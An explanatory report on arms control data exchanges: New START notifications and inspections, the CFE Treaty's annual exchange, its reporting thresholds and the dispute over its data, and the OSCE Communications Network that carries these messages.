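| May 2012 | Over 2,300 | 46 |
| Autumn 2018 | 16,444 | 277 |
| October 2019 | 18,803 | 313 |
| April 2020 | 19,852 | 328 |
| April 2021 | 21,727 | 328 |
| February 2023 | 25,449 | 328 |

The treaty had been in force for almost exactly twelve years by the last date, and it allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers. The averages are therefore:

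25,449 messages ÷ 12 years = about 2,120 a year

2,120 ÷ (2 × 800) = about 1.3 messages a year for each permitted launcher or bomber

Each side sent about 1,060 notifications a year, or three a day. That is roughly one per launcher every nine months, and about a tenth of the 9,999 that the numbering system allowed. The flow was uneven, though. *Resuming New START inspections must be a critical goal*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), notes that the two sides sometimes informed each other of movements several times in one day.

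The number of messages per launcher or bomber also rose over the years, so the number of weapons was a poor guide to the number of messages. In September 2011 the two sides had 1,914 launchers and bombers between them, and they exchanged about 0.9 messages for each in the first year. In the twelve months to October 2019 they exchanged 2,387 messages, or about 1.5 for each of the 1,554 launchers and bombers they had in March 2020. Russia's modernization may have caused the increase, since replacing an old missile with a new one takes several messages.

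### Why the rate is only rough

Dividing messages by launchers assumes that each message concerned one launcher, which was often not the case. One message could cover several missiles, such as those unloaded from the same submarine. A single missile sent for repair and returned could account for four or five messages. Missiles in storage had serial numbers and needed messages when they moved, but they did not count toward the 800.

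Many notifications did not report a change in the inventory. State Department slides from autumn 2011 divide the notifications into 43 types, covering movements, flight tests, inspections and new kinds of weapon. (The treaty has 42 formats, but their numbering runs up to 43, which may explain the difference.) But the department did not separate the notifications by type in its running totals.

Comparing notification rates with and without inspections gives a rough estimate of how many notifications the inspections produced. Between April 2020 and February 2023, when there were no inspections, the two sides exchanged 5,597 notifications in about 34 months, or 1,975 a year. In the twelve months to October 2019, when they carried out 36 inspections, they exchanged 2,387. The difference is 412 a year, about a sixth of the earlier traffic and about 11 per inspection. This estimate could be too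 high, because the pandemic may also have reduced movements by slowing maintenance work. But it suggests that most notifications concerned the weapons themselves. Excluding inspection notifications lowers the annual rate only from 1.3 to about 1.2 per permitted launcher.

The published totals showed very little of this activity. Between September 2019 and March 2020, the two countries' combined number of deployed missiles and bombers fell by 41, while they exchanged 1,049 notifications in roughly the same six months. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the small changes in the totals to launchers moving in and out of maintenance or waiting for upgrades. If one country removed ten missiles from their silos and loaded ten others, its published total would stay the same, but the other country would receive notifications about all twenty.

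### How inspectors tested the record

Inspections could begin on 6 April 2011, and the first American team arrived in Russia a week later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, with ten Type One inspections at operating bases and eight Type Two inspections at other facilities. Inspectors could also use a Type Two inspection to check that a state had destroyed a missile properly or was no longer using a former facility for treaty-limited items.

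The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their annual inspections for nine years, a total of 324. They made four more in early 2020 before inspections stopped, bringing the total to 328. They also inspected at a similar pace. In the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, their inspections were often within days of each other. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* records that by October of the second treaty year, the United States had used nine of its ten Type One inspections and five of its eight Type Two inspections, while Russia had used seven and five.

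The quota of 18 inspections a year was smaller than START I's 28, but there were also fewer sites to visit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, counted 35 Russian sites under New START and 70 sites in four countries under START I. It quoted Admiral Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. Dividing annual inspections by sites gives 0.51 for New START (18 ÷ 35) and 0.40 for START I (28 ÷ 70), an increase of less than a third. The increase is close to double only if each Type One inspection counts as two. There is good reason to count them that way, because inspectors on a Type One visit could check both the inventory and the warheads on a missile, which had taken separate inspections under START I.

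According to the Congressional Research Service, the hosts declared the number of warheads on each missile before a Type One inspection began, whereas the database gave only the total for the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but each warhead had to have its own cover, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

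The hosts had to declare a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. Otherwise, they could have declared the true figure for that missile and false figures for the rest.

Here is an invented base where the inspectors have three earlier records to compare.

| Date | Record | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Six-monthly database | 10 | 30 |
| 14 April | Notification that missile 507 has gone to a repair plant | 9 | Not stated |
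| 20 May | Briefing on arrival | 9 | 26 |
| 20 May | What the inspectors find | 9 | 3 on the missile they choose, as declared |

Suppose an inspection in February had shown that missile 507 carried three warheads. The inspectors would expect 27 on the remaining nine missiles, but the briefing lists 26. The difference is not necessarily an error, because the owner did not have to give notice of removing a warhead between updates. But if the inspectors found missile 507 at the base, or a tenth missile that the hosts could not explain, the notifications would be wrong.

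Inspectors could detect this by comparing serial numbers with the database's list for the base. They had the right to read the numbers on all non-deployed missiles at a site, but only on the deployed missiles and bombers they had selected.

The warhead counts covered far less of the force. Russia usually had around 500 deployed missiles and bombers, so ten checks a year covered about two percent of them. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* argues that the risk of exposure could also deter false declarations, since a state could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

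According to the same report, ordinary notifications also helped the United States estimate how many warheads Russia had deployed. When a missile left its launcher for a storage facility, its warheads no longer counted as deployed. When a submarine entered long-term maintenance and its missiles were removed, the total fell by much more. The notifications did not give the number of warheads, but an analyst who knew roughly how many each missile carried could use them to keep a running estimate between updates, which satellites alone could not provide.

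### Errors and corrections

Very little is public about mistakes in the notifications. The State Department's slides from autumn 2011 mention "differences and concerns with implementation" that the two sides were working to resolve, but give no examples. Slides from the following year report that the Bilateral Consultative Commission had met three times and produced two binding agreements and two joint statements on technical issues. The US Air Force kept statistics on errors in its notifications, but neither government appears to have published how many messages arrived late or needed correction.

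The indirect evidence suggests that errors were manageable. In February 2019 Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that both countries had complied with the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. When the United States accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, it cited Russia's refusal to allow inspections and its failure to hold a meeting of the commission. Neither breach involved false or missing data. If American officials had found a pattern of false notifications, they would have had good reason to cite it too, unless doing so would have revealed a secret source.

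The notifications may still have contained ordinary mistakes. At about 2,120 notifications a year, a one percent error rate would have produced about 21 faulty ones, which staff could have corrected without anyone outside the two governments hearing about it.

### Converted submarines and bombers

The best-known dispute over New START data concerned weapons that both sides knew about. In April 2014 the US Defense Department announced how it would reach the treaty's limits by February 2018. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the department planned to remove the nuclear capability of 30 B-52 bombers, convert 56 missile tubes on submarines (four on each boat) and empty 50 silos.

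An empty silo no longer counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it still counted toward the limit of 800, which included non-deployed launchers. Converted bombers and tubes no longer counted toward either limit.

Russia said it had no way to confirm that the United States could not return the converted launchers to nuclear use, according to two 2019 accounts by the Federation of American Scientists, *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* and *New START Treaty Data Shows Treaty Keeping Lid On Strategic Nukes*. Russia also complained to the US Congress in a letter that the federation calls unprecedented. The United States replied that it had followed the procedures Russia had accepted when it signed the treaty.

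The stakes were considerable because the United States had no room to spare under the ceiling. It declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2020. On the numbers in the 2014 plan, counting the converted ones again would give:

800 + 30 bombers + 56 tubes = 886

That is about 11 percent over the limit. In February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of violating the treaty's numerical restrictions, presumably referring to these launchers.

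Even if Russia had received an accurate notification of every conversion and read the serial number on every bomber, the two sides would still have disagreed about whether the converted items counted. To resolve this, they needed either conversions that were visibly hard to reverse or an agreement on how much evidence was enough.

The United States seems to have had the better case under the treaty's text, which, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, did not require conversions to be irreversible. But Russia's worry was also reasonable, because a conversion procedure gives little reassurance if the other side cannot see that it has worked, and 86 launchers would matter in a sudden build-up.

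The US Senate had worried about the same problem with Russian procedures. When it approved New START in December 2010, it required the president to certify each year that conversion and elimination procedures had not created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose. If he could not, he had to list any Russian procedure that remained unclear and explain what the United States was doing about it.

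Under START I, the missile tubes on the four converted Trident submarines still counted toward the total, so neither side had to judge whether the conversion was permanent. New START let a side remove converted launchers from its total, so it depended on the other side's confidence that the conversions were permanent.

American officials, for their part, wanted the treaty to cover two weapons that Russia was developing but had not yet deployed: a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik and a torpedo-like drone called Poseidon. Like the dispute over conversions, this was a disagreement about what belonged in the database, not about whether the entries were correct. The treaty allowed the two sides to add new kinds of weapon by agreement, but by October 2019 neither side had formally proposed doing so. The commission discussed the dispute over conversions but did not resolve it.

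### Notifications without inspections

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each had made only two of the 18 it was allowed that year, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The Arms Control Association (2021) reported that they planned to resume in late 2021, but they had not done so by February 2023, when the number of inspections under the treaty was still 328. By then each side had missed 16 inspections in the first year of the halt and 18 in each of the next two, for a total of 52.

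The notifications continued while inspections were halted. In April 2021, a year into the halt, the Federation of American Scientists judged that the notifications and the two sides' satellites had provided adequate verification. This was probably fair at the time, because American inspectors had used their full quota for nine years and their knowledge of Russia's bases was only a year old. The judgment became less convincing as time passed, because inspectors had not checked the notifications that updated the record. In 2023 the U.S. State Department explained that most notifications were meant to help verification "especially in combination with on-site inspections".

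Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not stop the exchange either, and the two governments traded their six-monthly data as usual on 1 March. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called this "nothing short of amazing" (quoted in Bugos, 2022, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). The Arms Control Association (2022) later put the number of notifications at 24,296, which means the two sides exchanged another 1,153 between that count and February 2023.

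Inspections were harder to restore. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the joint pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded by declaring all its facilities temporarily exempt. The American account dates this response to 9 August, but the Russian Foreign Ministry's statement is dated 8 August.

Russia argued that the arrangement had become one-sided because Western sanctions had made it hard for its inspectors and flight crews to obtain visas and other documents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022). In Russia's view, American teams could have inspected Russia while Russian teams could not have reached the United States. American officials denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. They also said that inspectors could take commercial flights,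 according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

The legal dispute was over the treaty's exemption clause. The State Department said that the clause applied when specific conditions at a particular facility made an inspection difficult, and that Russia had named no such conditions. This reading is more plausible than Russia's, because if one state could exempt every facility at once over a travel dispute, the right to inspect would last only as long as relations stayed good. Russia's complaint about reciprocity was valid if its teams could not travel, but the two governments' public statements do not show whether they could.

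The commission was the obvious place to settle this, but it had last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo from 29 November 2022, but Russia postponed the meeting the day before it was due to start. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, blamed American failures to carry out the treaty and the war in Ukraine. The treaty required the two sides to hold a requested session within 45 days of the proposed start date, and the missed deadline was the second breach in the American finding of January 2023.

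By this time the lack of inspections had also become a practical problem. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. According to the Arms Control Association (2023), the United States said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, although it thought Russia was probably under it at the end of the year.

Two undeclared warheads would have put Russia over the treaty's warhead limit, but inspections would have been unlikely to find them. If two of about 500 missiles had each carried one extra warhead, ten random checks in a year would have had only about a four percent chance of picking either missile. Inspectors were much more likely to detect cheating on a larger scale.

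Russia was still sending notifications on 27 February 2023, six days after Putin announced the suspension, but stopped the next day. On 27 February, Mallory Stewart, the American assistant secretary of state responsible for the treaty, said the suspension had not yet officially taken effect, according to ExchangeMonitor's *US still waiting for Russia to explain* (2023).

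## The CFE Treaty's annual exchange and its reporting thresholds

New START's two parties exchanged about 1.3 notifications a year for each launcher or bomber the treaty allowed. The CFE Treaty covered far more equipment. Its ceilings allowed the two groups of states 157,600 tanks, armoured combat vehicles, pieces of artillery, aircraft and helicopters between them. At New START's rate, that would have meant:

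157,600 × 1.3 = about 205,000 notifications a year, or 560 a day

Each notification would also have had to go to every other party, and there were 29 others after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. The negotiators settled for a much coarser record, in which each state reported once a year how many items of each type its military units held. Between exchanges, a state sent a message about a unit only if the unit's holdings had changed by a tenth or more, or if the unit's place in the army was about to change.

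### The exchange on 15 December

The parties first exchanged data on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty, according to FAS. They had 90 days to correct those figures. Once the treaty was in force, they exchanged data every 15 December, using the listings in FAS's text of the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*.

| Listing | What it held |
|---|---|
| Chart I | The chain of command of the land and air forces, down to brigades, regiments, air wings and independent battalions or squadrons |
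| Charts IIA and IIB | National totals by type, with the number in permanent storage |
| Charts IIIA and IIIB | The location and holdings of each unit, storage site, repair unit, training establishment and airfield |
| Chart IV | Equipment outside the armed forces, such as that of internal security troops, and equipment awaiting disposal |
| Chart V | Each declared site, the equipment there, and the units that inspectors could visit |
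| Chart VI | Airports, seaports and border crossings where inspectors could arrive |

A typical line in Chart IIIA would have shown that a regiment at a named place had 40 tanks of one type and a dozen armoured personnel carriers. A battalion had its own line only if it was independent or stationed away from its regiment. The listings also covered "look-alikes", vehicles that resembled a type the treaty limited but did not count toward the ceilings, so that an inspector who found 20 at a barracks would not mistake them for undeclared troop carriers.

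Every unit and every declared site had a record number that stayed the same in all later exchanges. Another state could follow a regiment from year to year, but not a particular tank. The coordinates were accurate to the nearest ten seconds, or about 310 metres, close enough to identify a barracks.

The listings overlapped, so a reader could check one against another. A division's figure had to equal the sum of its regiments' figures, and Chart V repeated the same equipment by site. If a clerk left a battalion's 12 howitzers out of Chart IIIA but included them in Chart V, the two charts would not match. They would still match if the state had left the battalion out of both.

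The data sent on 15 December described the situation on 1 January, so they were partly a forecast. A late delivery or an accident in the second half of December could make a figure wrong on the first day it applied. The negotiators presumably accepted this so that everyone would have current figures when the new year's inspections began.

### Storage, exports and the edge of the area

Chart III marked designated permanent storage sites "DPSS". Tanks in any other military depot counted as active, even if nobody drove them.

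Equipment awaiting export did not count toward the ceilings, so a state with too many tanks had an incentive to put some in this category. Each state had to report the total every year. But outside its declared sites, it had to give the location only if a site normally had more than 15 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and guns combined, more than five combat aircraft, or more than ten attack helicopters. A state with 150 tanks for export could have kept 15 at each of ten sites, and the other parties would have known the total but not the locations.

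The parties also exchanged annual totals for equipment that had entered or left the area of application. For arrivals, a state had to say whether the equipment had come as part of an organised unit, and for departures it gave the last reported location. Separate totals covered equipment that had entered or left service. With these, another state could check one year's exchange against the next. Suppose a state declares 4,000 tanks, and over the next year reports 120 new ones, 60 arrivals, 200 withdrawals from service and 150 departures:

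4,000 + 120 + 60 − 200 − 150 = 3,830

If the next exchange shows 3,900, the state has 70 tanks to explain. Even if the state reported honestly, the figures would not always have added up exactly. Under the protocol's wording, a tank that left in March and returned in May counted as an arrival but not as a departure, because departures included only equipment still outside the area.

Equipment that left and came back within seven days did not appear in these totals, so a unit near the boundary could train on the other side without having to report it. Equipment crossing the area between two places outside it was also exempt, unless it stayed longer than seven days. OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which never entered into force, would have added rules for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in transit through a party's territory.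 They could have spent up to 42 days in transit, with no more than 21 in any one country, without counting toward the limits of the countries they crossed. If another party asked about a transit, the states involved would have had seven days to answer.

### The 42-day and 10 percent rules

A party had to give at least 42 days' notice of a permanent change in the organisation of its forces, such as the creation of a regiment or its transfer to another division. An army planning to disband a regiment on 1 June, for example, had to announce it by 20 April. Armies usually plan such changes months ahead, so giving notice was little trouble, and the other parties had six weeks to photograph the garrison or arrange a visit.

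Under a separate rule, a government had to notify the other parties within five days if a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more from the last annual exchange. The notification gave the unit's actual holdings after the change, so recipients could replace the old figure.

Both rules concerned which unit a tank belonged to. The exchange listed a unit's "peacetime location", and a regiment could take all its tanks to a training ground 300 kilometres away without triggering either rule. The Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among all members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), covered notice of large exercises. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control and Confidence- and Security-Building* (von Arx, 2012) describes the Vienna Document as less intrusive than the CFE Treaty.

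### A regiment with 40 tanks

A regiment with 40 tanks had to report a gain or loss of four tanks, which is 10 percent, but not three. Because tanks come in whole numbers, the effective threshold depended on the size of the unit.

| Tanks at the last exchange | 10 percent | Smallest change that needed a message | Largest change that did not | As a share of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 percent |
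| 18 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 5.6 percent |
| 31 | 3.1 | 4 | 3 | 9.7 percent |
| 40 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 | 7.5 percent |
| 95 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 percent |

If ten regiments with 40 tanks each gave up three tanks apiece, they would lose 30 tanks in total, three quarters of a regiment's holdings, and the other parties would not learn of it until December. The rule also applied to divisions and larger formations, but this loss would not trigger it there either. When every regiment's loss is below 10 percent, their combined loss is too, in this case 30 out of 400, or 7.5 percent.

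If the 30 tanks all join one regiment that already has 40, its holdings rise by 75 percent and its government must send a notification within five days. The government could instead send three to each of ten other regiments without a notification. Moving them to a storage site probably wouldn't require one either, since the 10 percent rule refers to combat and support units and the protocol deals with storage sites in a separate paragraph. If the tanks left the area, they would appear in the next annual total of departures.

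A group with its full 16,500 active tanks in regiments of 40 would have had about 412 regiments, and could have removed three tanks from each, or 1,236 in all, without notifying anyone. It would probably have gained little, since the treaty was mainly meant to prevent surprise attacks, and an attacker would want tanks concentrated rather than spread thinly over hundreds of units or locked in depots. The rule required notification when an army concentrated tanks by reassigning them to a few units, but not in the more likely case, in which whole regiments drove to the border with their usual equipment. The parties relied on satellites and the Vienna Document to learn of such movements.

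### Small changes in one unit

A state could not avoid the 10 percent reporting threshold by moving a regiment's tanks a few at a time, because changes were measured against the last annual exchange rather than the most recent change.

| Date | Change | Tanks left | Total change since 1 January | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | None | 40 | 0 | Already in the annual exchange |
| 10 March | −2 | 38 | −2 (5 percent) | None |
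| 4 June | −1 | 37 | −3 (7.5 percent) | None |
| 20 September | −1 | 36 | −4 (10 percent) | By 25 September, giving the new figure of 36 |

If each change had been measured only against the previous figure, the regiment could have gone from 40 tanks to ten, a few at a time, without any single change reaching 10 percent. With a fixed starting point, the unreported change could not exceed three tanks in either direction. The protocol does not specify whether another message was required if the regiment lost a fifth tank in October, leaving its total change above 10 percent.

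The starting point for measuring changes was reset once a year. A regiment could give up three tanks in November and three more in January without a separate message, although the December exchange would have shown the first three. Changes made just after New Year could go unreported the longest. If a regiment lost three tanks on 2 January, the other parties might not learn of it until 15 December, 347 days later. Under START I, the recorded location of a missile could be wrong for at most 32 days.

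The rule also applied only to the net number in each category. A regiment could replace all 40 of its old tanks with new ones in a week, which might have doubled its fighting strength, and its government would not have had to report the new type until the next annual exchange.

### How the data set the number of inspections

The annual exchange also determined how many inspections each state had to accept, because the quota depended on the state's number of "objects of verification". These were mainly brigades, regiments, air wings and separate battalions with treaty-limited items, along with storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields where such items were routinely present. A declared site was a place with at least one object of verification.

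The treaty's inspection rules, reproduced on the Dutch government's legislation website (Overheid.nl, 1993), set the quota as a percentage. The table applies these rules to a state with 104 objects of verification.

| Period | Quota | Inspections for 104 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days after entry into force | 20 percent | 20 |
| Each year of the three-year reduction period | 10 percent | 10 |
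| First 120 days after the reductions | 20 percent | 20 |
| Every year after that | 15 percent | 15 |

Twenty percent of 104 is 20.8, but the American commentary in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* argues for rounding down, because under the treaty inspections may "not exceed" the quota. The share was highest in the two 120-day periods because the parties wanted to check the starting inventory and then the result of the reductions. It was lowest in between, when inspectors could watch equipment being destroyed as often as they liked without using any quota.

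A state had to announce an inspection at least 36 hours before its team reached the border or airport. It had to name the point of entry but not the site, which it could disclose after the team arrived. Up to nine inspectors could spend up to 48 hours at the site. No state could use more than half of another state's inspection quota in a calendar year, or inspect a member of its own group more than five times a year. Without the five-inspection limit, a state's allies could have used up its quota with friendly inspections.

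Because the quota was a percentage, a state that reported fewer objects received fewer inspections. A state could choose to count battalions within 15 kilometres of each other or of their regiment's headquarters as part of the regiment. An army of 100 regiments, each with one battalion stationed 16 kilometres from regimental headquarters, would have 200 objects and have to accept 30 inspections a year. If it moved each battalion two kilometres closer, it could report 100 objects and accept 15 inspections. The loss for the other side would be smaller than it looks, because a visit to a regiment would now include its battalion.

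Marines were a more serious gap. Their tanks counted toward the ceilings, but FAS explains that marine units were not objects of verification, so inspectors had no right to visit them as declared sites. The other parties could only request a challenge inspection of an area they chose, up to 65 square kilometres, outside the declared sites. The state concerned could refuse if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited items.

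Challenge inspections also could not have found hidden equipment by searching at random. The parties' forces were spread over 2.3 million square miles, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or about six million square kilometres. That is more than 90,000 times the maximum area of a single challenge inspection, and in an ordinary year a state with 100 objects of verification had to accept no more than three such inspections. They were useful mainly when a satellite image had already raised suspicion about a particular place.

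### Equipment moved east of the Urals

The Soviet Union exploited gaps in these rules before it signed the treaty. A week before the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons to Asia. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number at more than 57,000. The treaty required no data or inspections east of the Urals, and it did not oblige the Soviet Union to destroy any weapons there.

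The transfers also reduced the number of inspections. Soviet diplomats explained that many of the units involved no longer had any treaty-limited items, and the number of Soviet objects of verification fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspection quota for the first 120 days was 20 percent of these objects, so it would have fallen from about 300 to fewer than 200. Once the reductions were over, the annual quota would have been fewer than 150 instead of about 225.

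None of this broke the treaty, which did not apply to equipment that had left before signature. But the other parties did treat a smaller transfer as a serious breach. The Soviet data at signature showed that 6,289 items had gone to marines, coastal defence, civil defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the country's ICBMs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and several other countries suspended ratification over the transfer.

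The dispute ended in June 1991 with two Soviet pledges. One dealt with the marines and coastal defence forces. In the other, which was politically binding, Moscow promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 pieces of artillery and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995. The total of 14,500 was about a quarter of what it had moved there.

The data exchange worked fairly well here because the Soviet Union's own figures revealed the transfer to the marines, and the other parties had time to object before the treaty bound them. But the exchange could not address the 57,000 items east of the Urals.

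### The reductions of the 1990s

By the November 1995 deadline, the parties had disposed of 47,424 items, or 95 percent of what the treaty required, according to *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner 1997). The total included 18,295 tanks and 17,435 armoured combat vehicles. The Soviet Union had sent more items east than this total. Reductions continued after the deadline, and Watson (2020) gives totals of more than 70,000 weapons destroyed and more than 5,000 inspections under the treaty.

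Germany, which had inherited East Germany's army, met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving surplus weapons to NATO allies. Wallner still puts the cost of the whole process at more than 100 million German marks. Belarus stopped work in February 1995 because of the expense, saying it would rather sell its tanks than pay to destroy them. It resumed in October after receiving a first instalment of technical aid and a German promise of support, but this was too late to meet the deadline.

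By the end of 1995, Russia had fulfilled only about a third of the Soviet pledge on equipment east of the Urals. The other parties extended the deadline to 2000 and agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave the vehicles outside with their hoods up to decay. This method was cheap and probably effective enough for tanks that nobody intended to repair.

### Accuracy and disputes

The parties carried out 2,351 inspections between the treaty's entry into force and the end of the reductions. Wallner writes that, apart from isolated cases, these turned up no serious difficulties or signs of violations, and that most of the data were accurate. For security reasons, inspectors could not visit the parts of the Caucasus affected by fighting, so nobody could check what Armenia and Azerbaijan had lost or captured in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

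Paperwork problems were more common. Some states missed the December deadline, left out notifications or sent contradictory figures, mostly because their officials were overworked or could not get information from areas in crisis. Small states also struggled to use their inspection rights. By the end of 1995, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had carried out no inspections. NATO members coordinated their inspections and took guest inspectors from allied countries on 1,247 of 1,557. They later invited inspectors from the eastern states too, and in 1994 they offered those states access to VERITY, a NATO database of all the exchanges, notifications and inspection reports. Every eastern state except Moldova accepted. With 30 parties to the treaty, the shared database probably helped the smaller ones as much as their inspection rights did, because it let them read the results of inspections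 they could not afford to carry out.

The most serious case of false data concerned the treaty's "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the area, where Russia and Ukraine had to keep their forces especially small. Russia said it needed more equipment in the Caucasus, where it was fighting in Chechnya. Its figures for the flanks omitted its marines and coast guard, a paratroop regiment with peacekeeping duties, and equipment in districts that it expected a new agreement to remove from the zone. Russia also listed several hundred weapons as awaiting removal from the area, a category not in the treaty. Wallner writes that the figures were "prettified" by almost 50 percent, a discrepancy that overworked officials could not explain.

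The parties settled the matter in May 1996 by shrinking the flank zone and raising Russia's limits there to roughly what it already had. In return, Russia had to report its flank forces every six months instead of every year, and every three months for Kushchevskaya, where it had a maintenance depot. It also accepted ten extra inspections a year in the areas removed from the zone. Ukraine had to report any change of more than five percent in the Odessa region, half the usual threshold. It could keep 400 tanks there, so it had to report a change of 21 or more. The parties tightened the reporting rules only in these places, where distrust was greatest.

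Some violations came to light because the violating state reported them. In late 1995 Armenia was slightly above its limits, and Azerbaijan and Belarus were further above theirs. Azerbaijan was still declaring holdings above its limits in 2010. By then Russia, which had suspended the treaty in 2007, was no longer sending any data.

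## The OSCE Communications Network

Each New START notification went to one recipient. A CFE notification went to as many as 29, and a message to all the other states in the Vienna Document now goes to 56. The states in the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document belong to the OSCE, whose 57 members include the United States, Canada and the countries of Central Asia. They share one computer system for these messages, the OSCE Communications Network.

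The Vienna Document of 1990 called for direct links between capitals to supplement diplomatic channels. The Netherlands set up the network in 1992, according to the OSCE's *Communications Network*. Embassies could have delivered the same messages, but a government would have had to hand over dozens of separate notes, and some small states do not have an embassy in every capital. A separate line between every two capitals would not have been practical either. For today's 57 states it would take:

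57 × 56 ÷ 2 = 1,596 lines

With a central server, each capital needs only one link to the server, or 57 in all.

### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's decision-making body for military matters, took over the network after a ministerial meeting in December 1993. The OSCE's *Decision No. 5/99* (1999) assigns the detailed work to a Communications Group, which meets three times a year and oversees security, software and operating procedures. The Conflict Prevention Centre, part of the OSCE's secretariat in Vienna, chairs the group and runs the network day to day.

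The network's rules were once a chapter of the Vienna Document. Decision 5/99 replaced that chapter with a separate document, and none of the twelve chapters in the 1999 edition of the Vienna Document covers communications. The Forum can therefore change the network's rules without reopening the Vienna Document. Separating them was probably a sensible precaution, because the states agreed on only five decisions about the Vienna Document between 2000 and 2009, according to von Arx. One of them, in 2001, concerned distributing information electronically, nine years after the network opened.

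Under the 1999 rules, the states share the cost of the central mail server according to the OSCE's ordinary scale of contributions. Each state pays for its own equipment and staff training, and for sending its messages to the server. It also pays to have them forwarded to the recipients, and the Conflict Prevention Centre bills it for this once a year. If every delivery costs the same, a Vienna Document message to 56 states costs nearly twice as much to forward as a CFE message of the same length to 29. The rules required the Communications Group to look for cheaper ways of sending messages. The OSCE's *Permanent Council Decision No. 492* concerns a supplementary budget to modernize the network.

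### From a mail server to encrypted internet links

In 1999 the network consisted of end-user stations, which were computers in the capitals, and a central mail server that passed messages between them. States paid separately for each transmission, which suggests that they used lines billed by use. These lines may not have suited large files. In December 2002 the United States gave every other state a CD-ROM with updated data and digital photographs of its equipment, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006).

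The stations now connect to the servers in Vienna over the internet. Each has a PC and a cryptographic device that encrypts everything the station exchanges with Vienna. The OSCE counts about 150 stations in "almost all" of the 57 capitals. A capital can have several because foreign ministries, defence ministries and arms control agencies can each have their own.

The network has three main applications. Officials use one for formal messages between states and another to submit their annual data on military forces. They can use the third to analyse everything the states have exchanged since the network began, so a treaty office can compare a new figure with one from ten years earlier without searching through old messages.

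### Sending one message to 56 governments

Suppose Portugal plans to add 1,200 soldiers to a combat unit for 30 days from 1 June. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff interpret the Vienna Document, a state must report an increase of 1,000 troops in an active unit if it lasts more than 21 days. If the increase is not in Portugal's annual calendar of military activities, Portugal must send a notification 42 days ahead, by 20 April. If the increase were unplanned, Portugal would have to send the notification no later than the start of the increase.

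The standard message format exists in all six OSCE working languages (English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish), so a recipient can find the start date without knowing the language the sender used. Any remarks in ordinary prose must also be in one of the six, so a Portuguese officer cannot write them in Portuguese. Each state names at least two languages in which it prefers to receive messages, and the sender should add a translation where the recipients need one. A state that asked for Russian and German would still have to do some translating if it received a message in French and English.

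The officer can address the message to all the other states or only some. If a recipient has no station, the officer must also send a copy to the Conflict Prevention Centre, which forwards it. States without a station can therefore take part, but they depend on the sender remembering to include the Centre.

Every connected state must be able to send and receive notifications around the clock. Messages count as official communications of the sending state. Decision 5/99 sets no deadline for acknowledging them, although the network's operating procedures may. A one-hour acknowledgement rule like the one between Washington and Moscow would produce far more traffic here, because each message sent to all states would bring 56 replies.

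### Several agreements on one network

The agreements that use the network have different members.

| Agreement | States | Use of the network |
|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | 30 | Annual data exchange and notifications |
| Vienna Document | 57 | Annual data on forces; defence plans; notice of exercises and troop increases |
| Open Skies Treaty | A different group of OSCE states | Messages about unarmed observation flights |
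| Dayton agreement on arms control in the former Yugoslavia | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia | Management of exchanged data |
| OSCE measures on cyber security | 57, voluntarily | Notifications and exchanges of views |

The OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 5/17* (2017) approved the use of the network for cyber security. The Dayton agreement was added in 2024.

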